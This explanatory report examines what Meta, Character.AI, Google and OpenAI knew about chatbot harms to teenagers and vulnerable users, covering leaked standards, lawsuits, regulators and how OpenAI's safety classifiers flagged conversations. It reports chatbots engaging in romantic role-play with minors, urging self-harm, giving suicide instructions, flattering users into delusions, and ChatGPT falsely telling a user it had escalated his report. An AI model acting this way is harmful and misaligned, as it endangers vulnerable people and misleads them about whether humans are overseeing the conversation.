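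Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said the company's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted it had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised document.

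"Erroneous" is a fair description of the policy, but it does little to explain how the policy came about. The rules set a separate limit for children under 13, so whoever wrote them had considered how a chatbot should talk to children of different ages, although an approver could easily have missed one example in a document of that length. The standards included a caution that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. They are therefore good evidence of what Meta was prepared to tolerate, but they don't show how often its chatbots spoke to children this way.

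The document is also unusual because it records approval instead of a warning. Outsiders know that testers had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update, but not who overruled them. The Meta standards list the departments that signed off, which brings the decision much closer to company policy. In *15th August 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found the secrecy frustrating, because such papers are "some of the best documentation out there" of how chatbots can be expected to behave.

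In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US Senator Hawley (2025) asked Meta for every draft, marked-up revision and final version of the standards by 19 September, and asked who had approved them. The drafts could reveal more than the final text because they might show who added the rule and whether anyone objected. However, a senator's letter does not have the force of a subpoena. US Senator Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots entirely.

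### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

The emails that New Mexico obtained in discovery became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial. The state said they showed that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable limits on its chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the main documents.

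| Date | Source | What it says | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | It is not "advisable or defensible" to market romantic AI characters under 18 to adults | His own view |
| Reply to Sinha | Antigone Davis, head of global safety | Staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors" | Her own view |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | Zuckerberg believed that Meta should block explicit conversations for at least younger teens, and adults' romances with underage characters | Relays Zuckerberg's view |
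| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship" | Relays Zuckerberg's view |
| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Staff "pushed hard for parental controls", but leaders of the AI group refused and called it Mark's decision | Relays what others said about Zuckerberg |
| Not reported | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Asked whether Meta really wanted its companions to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers | His own view |

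The state's summary conflates the risk that an adult might create a romantic character who is a child with the risk that a real teenager might have a romance with a chatbot. In the quoted emails, Sinha and Davis objected to the first, and according to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed. On the second, he reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least" younger teens, which did not rule out non-explicit romance. By March, according to the two employees, staff were working on romance chatbots that would be available to people under 18.

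Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even the documents it had chosen showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. The February message supports Stone on both points. But his answer does not address parental controls, and the documents suggest that staff asked for a specific safeguard in that area and were turned down.

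Reuters noted that Zuckerberg had written none of the documents. The March exchange is the weakest evidence against him personally, because an employee was repeating what leaders of the AI group had said about his decision, and managers may invoke the chief executive to end an argument. It is much better evidence that the AI group heard the request for parental controls and turned it down.

The emails also show that three executives responsible for safety or policy objected to some form of romantic or sexual chatbot. Sinha did so around the time of the launch in early 2024. Their objections concerned sexual content and Meta's reputation, however, and none of the quoted messages mentions delusions, suicide or emotional dependence.

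In January 2026, days before the emails became public, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready.

### What the New Mexico court decided

At the trial, which began on 2 February 2026, the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. The state's lawyer told jurors the company had known internally that young people's safety was not its priority. Meta responded that it had never been able to guarantee child safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*.

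Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That was the worst result, and companies often write such tests to provoke bad replies, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of ordinary conversations broke the rules. But a company that had seen that figure could not reasonably assume its rules were working.

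On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total came to $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of how many young people Meta misled, and does not measure the number of harmful chatbot conversations.

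Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In August he ruled that it had and ordered it to pay another $567 million, most of it for mental health treatment. He found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise use in ways that harmed teenagers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites, among other evidence, an internal report showing that Meta had understood by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like".

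Chatbots were a small part of that ruling. The one paragraph about them in the factual findings cites an expert on how people can misuse chatbots for sexualised conversations, not the emails about Zuckerberg, so the court never settled whether he had overruled his staff on chatbots. But Biedscheid was impatient with Meta's defence. He observed that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, and had then expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He wrote that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". That reasoning resembles constructive knowledge and does not require an email predicting the misuse.

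He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with someone under 18, which is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted in January 2024. The company must file a public progress report with the court every six months for five years, although the five-year period can be suspended during an appeal. The reports will cover Meta's compliance with the order, but they need not include its research or its staff's warnings.

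Meta said it would appeal and that it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Before the ruling, it had argued that the state's proposals would infringe parents' rights and stifle free expression, and said it had introduced 13 safety measures in the past year, according to Fortune (2026). Biedscheid adopted several of Meta's proposals and rejected some of the state's. The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of the company's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put at about $60 billion.

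### The Garcia lawsuit and what Google knew

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to do so. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

While working at Google, Character.AI's founders developed a chatbot that Google declined to release. In the lawsuit, Garcia alleged that Google therefore already knew the technology was dangerous when it supported Character.AI. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders.

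That refusal is weak evidence of what Google knew about the risk to teenagers, because Google's stated concerns were general and Character.AI's chatbots were a different product. Google's safety experts warned about dependence in December 2022, which is much closer to Garcia's allegation. That warning came a year after the founders had left, so it is better evidence of what Google knew when it made the 2024 deal.

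Google has said that it played no role in developing Character.AI's products. If that is true, it is a strong answer to the claim that Google helped make a defective product, but it does not establish what Google knew about the risks.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims, including claims against Google. Because a judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, the ruling meant only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved hers.

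Character.AI and Google both settled in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). No court has decided what Google knew, and the settlement removed the most obvious opportunity for its internal messages to become public.

### The psychologists' warnings

Garcia's lawsuit also alarmed the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists. In February 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, addressed a panel at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. He told the panel about two teenagers, one of them Setzer, who had consulted Character.AI chatbots that presented themselves as therapists or psychologists.

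Evans told the panel that the chatbots encouraged users' beliefs even when they became dangerous, whereas a trained clinician would have challenged them. He was describing sycophancy, two months before OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made its chatbot flatter users. The APA asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that claim to be mental health professionals.

Character.AI replied that it displayed notices telling users that its characters were not real people and warning them not to rely on the characters for professional advice. Such notices do some good, but a character may contradict them for an hour by repeatedly claiming to be a qualified therapist. Lonely or unwell users are probably more likely than most to believe the character.

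That September, Mitch Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, repeated the association's concerns to a Senate subcommittee. He said adolescents are unusually sensitive to social approval, so an agreeable chatbot has an especially strong effect on them.

The APA had no access to Character.AI's files, so its warnings are not evidence of what the company's own staff had noticed. But the company responded to the warnings publicly, which shows that it had heard by February 2025 that psychologists considered its characters dangerous.

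### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026. The complaint makes five claims and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Like the APA, the state objected to chatbots that called themselves psychologists and gave minors mental health advice. Many of the specific allegations were blacked out until Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October.

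The newly visible passages include conversations from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and advised them to starve themselves. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. Horwitz cautions that it is unclear whether these conversations came from ordinary users or from people testing the product. The complaint gives only some of their ages.

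An email from March 2025 is better evidence of what Character.AI knew. A user wrote to the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, called the user "just a kid who have mental illness" and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The user sent this report directly to the company, so its receipt does not have to be inferred. It arrived five months after Garcia sued over a teenager's suicide and a month after Evans spoke to the FTC, so the company had good reason to be watching for such messages.

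The reporting on the complaint does not show who read the email or what they did about it. A warning can reach a company's help desk without reaching anyone who can change the product, as with the complaint a user in India made to Microsoft about its Sydney chatbot. If Kentucky's case goes ahead, discovery could reveal whether staff passed the email on, how many similar emails they received and whether anyone counted them.

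The complaint also draws on the company's account records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by 13 March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of these, about one in ten, belonged to users who had given an age under 18. Character.AI admitted teenagers at the time, so the figure doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the company could not have thought minors were rare. The true share was probably higher, since children can lie about their age.

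Character.AI has said that it prioritises users' safety, but it did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted complaint. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it has added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour described in the complaint. That result is reassuring about the present, but it comes from one journalist's test after the company had changed its product, so it gives little evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

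No court has ruled on Kentucky's allegations. On 12 October, five days after Coleman filed the unredacted complaint, Character.AI's parent company applied for bankruptcy protection, citing high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but the law exempts states that are enforcing their own regulations.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the company would have to address child safety and privacy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several of them had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's lawsuit and had failed to reach an agreement with it before it filed for bankruptcy. They alleged that it had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment "despite knowing" that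 they posed serious risks. The states have yet to prove this claim of actual knowledge in court.

The bankruptcy also makes it unclear who will control the company's records. The states want users to be able to delete their data before any sale, because the conversations include disclosures about mental health and a buyer might use them to train other models. But those conversations could also be evidence of what the chatbots told vulnerable people. A court may have to keep copies for the lawsuits while stopping a buyer from exploiting them.

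### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent orders for information to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suing a company or accusing it of breaking the law. Companies have to answer, and the FTC can ask a court to make them.

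The agency wanted to know how the companies measured, tested for and monitored harm, both before a chatbot's release and afterwards, especially harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they:

- approved characters and made money from the time people spent with them
- told users and parents about risks
- enforced their own rules, including age limits
- used the personal information that people revealed in conversation

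Full answers to the FTC's questions would fill many gaps in the public record. For example, they could show whether a company tested long conversations before a launch, or started looking for signs of dependence only after a lawsuit. Because the FTC asked every company similar questions, it could also compare the companies, which is almost impossible with leaks and lawsuits that expose one company at a time.

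But the public may never read the answers. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and companies are likely to claim that unpublished safety tests fall into one of those categories. The agency can publish a report that combines the answers without attributing them to particular companies. It did so in September 2024, after a similar study of social media and video services that began in December 2020. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in 2029.

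The FTC can use the companies' confidential answers to decide whom to investigate, and a company that has described its testing to a regulator will find it harder to give a different account later. But the answers don't help parents who are choosing a chatbot for a child in the meantime.

### California's reporting law

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, makes some information public routinely. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, but the law exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service.

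Operators must have a procedure to stop their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on their websites. The procedure must include referring users in danger to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human.

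From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each report must include the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must describe how the operator detects and responds to users' suicidal thoughts, and how the operator prevents its chatbot from discussing suicide in harmful ways. Operators may not include users' personal information.

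The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 30,000 the next, more of its users may have been in crisis, it may have gained users, or its software may have become better at detecting distress. A company whose software misses most cases could report the fewest referrals. The reports would be far more informative if they included the number of users and the share of cases missed, but the law does not require either.

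The law also doesn't require companies to disclose staff warnings, failed safety tests or research on dependence and delusions. If it had been in force in early 2025, OpenAI could have complied without mentioning that its testers found the April update sycophantic. However, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In such a suit, their lawyers could ask for the internal documents that the annual reports leave out.

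## Conversations that OpenAI's own systems flagged, 2025–2026

OpenAI's software scores individual messages for signs of danger. This already produces far more detailed information than California will require from 2027, when chatbot companies must report how often they refer users to a crisis service. According to the parents of a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, the software had flagged hundreds of messages in his conversations. It also flagged the account of a Canadian who carried out a school shooting in February 2026, and in that case OpenAI's staff read the messages and argued over whether to call the police.

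### How software flags a message

The scoring programs, called classifiers, read a message and give it a score for each kind of danger, such as self-harm or violence. The score works like a probability, so 0.9 means that the message very probably belongs in that category. The company sets a threshold above which a score triggers further action. A lower threshold catches more people in trouble, including those who only hint at their plans, but it also flags more people who are joking or writing a crime novel.

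OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the week the teenager's parents sued, describes what happens above the threshold. The software blocks any ChatGPT reply that a classifier finds goes against the model's safety training, with stricter limits for minors and people who have not logged in. If the software detects a user planning to hurt someone else, it sends the conversation to a small team that is trained on OpenAI's usage policies and can ban the account. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police.

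When a user wrote about suicide, ChatGPT was supposed to respond with sympathy and direct them to a crisis line. OpenAI did not refer these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it described human review only for threats to other people. A message about suicide could therefore get a very high score without any employee reading it.

OpenAI admitted that harmful content sometimes got through, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI was less prepared for delusions because its first safeguards had focused on acute self-harm. In its example, a user who has not slept for two nights cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not treat this as dangerous, and could reinforce the idea by asking curious questions about it.

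OpenAI also has an intelligence and investigations team, which it describes as analysts, investigators and security engineers who track malicious uses of its models. OpenAI set the team up to catch people who abuse ChatGPT, so its purpose did not cover suicidal teenagers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in early 2025 the team was looking for fraud and other abuse and not yet for users in distress. Its published work reflects those priorities. OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes people who used ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs under false personas.

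### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine was 16 when he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By March he was telling it that it was his only friend, according to transcripts his family gave to PolitiFact. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content and that the company never intervened, Ars Technica reported.

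According to the complaint, 181 of those messages scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

If the scores were probabilities that a message concerned self-harm, as they appear to be, then about 21 or more of the top 23 messages did, as did at least half of the other 158 that scored above 50%, for a total of about 100 or more from one account. OpenAI may have scaled its scores differently, but even a high threshold of 90% would have drawn attention to Adam 23 times.

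The family also says that OpenAI advertises up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well software detects something rare. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of all users.

The complaint also covers the written rules for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), the family says the model had to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but on suicide it was instructed to "take extra care" and merely "try" to prevent harm. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the family alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on suicide twice in the year before Adam died. They say OpenAI told the model in May 2024 to continue such conversations instead of refusing them, and removed suicide from its list of forbidden content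 in February 2025.

The comparison with copyright is a weak criticism of OpenAI because the two kinds of refusal carry different risks. Someone who is refused song lyrics loses very little, but someone who mentions suicide and is refused may feel rejected and stop looking for help, so a rule that keeps the conversation going can be safer. That does not justify answering questions about suicide methods, which OpenAI says it has trained its models to refuse since early 2023. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed instructions anyway. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI failed to enforce its own rule.

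OpenAI replied in November 2025 in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, saying that the complaint had used "selective portions of [Adam's] chats that require more context" and that its own court filing included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The missing context could matter a great deal to whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, but it is a weaker response to the complaint about the flags. If Adam was already ill before he confided in ChatGPT, the flags were even more likely to be correct.

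### Whether a flag counts as knowledge

It would be odd to say that OpenAI had actual knowledge of a flag that no employee had seen, since the flag was only a score in a database. California law treats a company as knowing what its agents should have passed on, but that rule concerns people, and a court might well regard a classifier as equipment, like a smoke alarm.

Constructive knowledge is a better fit, because a company whose own systems flag self-harm can hardly say that it had no means of learning about the risk. The Raines could argue that a company using ordinary care would have arranged for someone to look at an account with 20 self-harm flags a week. OpenAI could answer that the flags were meant to steer ChatGPT's replies towards crisis lines, and that ordinary care does not oblige a company to have strangers read teenagers' private messages. Both arguments are reasonable, but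 the family's gets stronger with each additional flag, since several months of increasingly frequent flags are harder to excuse missing than a single one.

To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs would have to show that senior managers knew of the danger, and flags that nobody read are weak evidence of that. They might do better to ask who decided not to send self-harm flags to a human reviewer, and what that person knew about how many flags there were. That looks like a policy decision that a senior manager would make.

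Early in a lawsuit, plaintiffs do not yet have to prove that a company knew of a risk. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI accepted that she had sufficiently alleged Google's actual knowledge of the chatbot's harms, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped bring the case. The case settled before Garcia had to prove the allegation.

The case of Allan Brooks raises the same problem for delusions. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the conversation in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This is good evidence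 that OpenAI had the means to detect such a spiral, but it does not show that anyone at the company saw a flag at the time.

Brooks also tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review, and that his distress had automatically set off a critical internal flag. Adler says both statements were false. Brooks had reason to believe he had warned the company, when he had only told the chatbot.

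### The October 2025 estimates

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Altman had recently reported, the first group came to about 560,000 people and the other two to about 1.2 million each. In *OpenAI wants to moderate your content*, Platformer described millions of people a week sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm.

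To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote guides to the signs of each problem, had mental health experts review them, and then looked for those signs in real conversations. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in only 0.01% of messages. The share of users is higher, at 0.07% in a given week, because one such message is enough for a user to be counted.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The uncertainty is large. For example, if the true rate of psychosis or mania were 0.05%, and the software found 80% of those people but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would report 0.07% (0.04% plus 0.03%). If the true rate were 0.14%, and the software found only half of the real cases but made no false alarms, it would also report 0.07%.

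Clinicians reviewed the definitions and also graded replies from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. They found undesirable replies 39–52% less common in the newer model. OpenAI's headline claim was that the update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, but that figure comes from its own automated measurements and uses a different baseline. The clinicians' figure deserves more trust, even though they often disagreed with one another about individual replies.

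Adler had already objected to relying on such disclosures, writing in a passage quoted by Raicu that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". The October figures showed that more than a million people a week were discussing suicide with ChatGPT, which reflected badly on OpenAI, but the company released them alongside the news that it had reduced the problem. It also gave rates for only one period. Without figures from before and after the April 2025 update, outsiders could not tell whether the flattering version of ChatGPT had made matters worse.

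The estimates also limit how OpenAI can defend itself over anything that happened after October 2025. It can no longer truthfully say, as it could in 2023, that it had no idea how common these conversations were.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", a phrase Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes from a later lawsuit. The flag led to human review because the danger was to other people.

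About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met the standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

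OpenAI closed the account. Van Rootselaar opened another and kept using ChatGPT. The company says it did not learn of the second account until after the shooting.

The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and offered to help.

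This warning reached senior managers, who considered it and made a decision. Many warnings in earlier years never reached anyone who could act on them, or there is no record of how far they got. OpenAI has not disputed that it knew about the account, so the argument is about whether it responded reasonably.

In April, Altman apologised in a letter to the local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already asked for a national rule on when AI companies must report a user. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, had told OpenAI's representatives in February that the government would make changes itself if the company did not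 make them quickly.

### Who decided not to call the police

On 29 April, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed the first seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of victims and their families. The claims included negligence, wrongful death, product liability and aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, another 30 people who had been at the school sued, including students, teachers and a principal.

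The September complaints added the allegation that OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team had found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads the global affairs team. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. They have not named Lehane as a defendant.

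Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision". Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and not in any way to Lehane, and that political and public relations factors played no part.

Kwon's denial is stronger evidence about Lehane's role than the plaintiffs' claim, which they make only on information and belief. Kwon spoke on the record about teams he runs, and a false statement about who reports to whom would be easy to expose. He is not a neutral witness, though, because if Lehane had no part in the decision, people in Kwon's own departments most likely made it. In his statement to NPR, Kwon also did not deny the older and better-supported claim that some staff wanted to call the police, and he did not say who turned them down.

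Emails from June 2025 could settle most of this dispute if the case reaches discovery. A message from Lehane's office about the referral would discredit Kwon's account. Emails showing that only investigators and lawyers discussed it would largely refute the plaintiffs' theory, but not the claim that OpenAI was negligent, which does not depend on whether anyone worried about publicity.

### Privacy, false alarms and the duty to warn

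In 1976, the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need a court to find that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers even though it is not a therapist, has never met its users and deals with hundreds of millions of them.

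The best argument against reporting more users is the number of false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. Software catches 90% of them, or 72, and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 other users, or about 8,000. Fewer than 1% of flagged users are dangerous. If the company passed every flag to the police, officers would visit thousands of novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, some of them mentally ill, and a visit from armed police can itself end badly. Users who heard about it would stop confiding in ChatGPT, including some it might have persuaded to get help.

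A flag that survives human review is more likely to be real. In a made-up example where reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep three-quarters of the real ones, 80 harmless users and 54 dangerous ones remain, so about 40% of the people still on the list are planning an attack. The false-alarm argument is therefore much weaker for Tumbler Ridge than for flags in general, because about a dozen employees had discussed the posts before managers made their decision, and some were worried enough to want the police contacted.

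OpenAI may nevertheless have followed its own rule correctly. The rule required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the attack came eight months after the flag. If so, the fault was in the rule, which provided for nothing beyond a ban when a threat was credible but not imminent. The ban also made it harder for the company to notice if the threat became imminent, because it lost sight of Van Rootselaar until after the shooting.

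A rule for suicide needs a different balance, because the person at risk is also the person whose privacy is at stake. Privacy is a defensible reason for OpenAI's refusal to send the police to suicidal users. It is a weaker reason for not letting a trained person read the conversation, particularly when the company lets people read chats for other purposes. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to reveal that people read users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Two users have proposed a class action over the practice, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

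A company that lets people read users' conversations for product development would struggle to argue that human review is too intrusive in an emergency. Emergency review does require more personal information, because a reviewer who wants to help a suicidal user eventually needs a name or phone number, which a worker rating replies does not need.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks companies should not be settling these questions. He told Bond that only the companies that profit from the technology check its safety systems, and he wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Eby's national standard would do something similar. It would also protect companies from the suspicion that they had kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, because they could no longer choose whether to report.

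### Whether reviewers can keep up

A duty to review flagged conversations would achieve little without enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up with the disturbing content". A woman who did this work, whom the article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

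OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 100,000 hours, or a full working week for 2,500 people. A company could cut this workload sharply by reviewing only accounts with repeated high scores, as Adam Raine's reportedly had, but its software would have to track users over time instead of judging each message alone.

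OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. A model writes them in rare, high-risk cases, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time when a later request looks innocent by itself. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long it should remain relevant.

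| Type of test | Improvement in safe replies: suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe replies: harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company ran these tests itself, on conversations it designed to be difficult. The percentages also mean little without the starting rate of safe replies, because a 50% improvement might have been from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The summaries are a sensible response to the pattern in the Raine complaint, where the danger was spread across months of messages. But they change what ChatGPT says and do not by themselves bring a case to a person's attention.

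OpenAI had also promised controls that would show parents more about how their teenagers use ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported that these protections had not worked as parents would expect. The same month, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use the product.

### Florida's lawsuit and the other cases

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, while failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

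Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These states also mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They cite whistleblowers, and safety testing they consider inadequate, as evidence that the company should have known better. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app.

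A state that sues OpenAI over misleading marketing has an easier task in one respect than a grieving family, because it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can focus on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it had reason to believe. OpenAI's published admissions that its safeguards weaken in long conversations could help plaintiffs argue that it knew of a defect, but could also help OpenAI show that it was telling people about one from August 2025.

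Private cases have multiplied quickly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed eight product liability suits against OpenAI in early November 2025. By December 2026, the main groups of cases over physical and psychological harm numbered about 80, nearly half of them from the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

| Cases | Number | Where | Latest reported step |
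|---|---|---|---|
| Users and families, including the Raines, the Shamblins and Brooks | 33 | San Francisco Superior Court | Judge Ethan Schulman is handling them together |
| Tumbler Ridge victims | 37 | Federal court, San Francisco | Plaintiffs filed 7 in April 2026 and 30 in September |
| State attorneys general | 9 | Each state's own courts | Florida sued in June 2026, the other eight in October |
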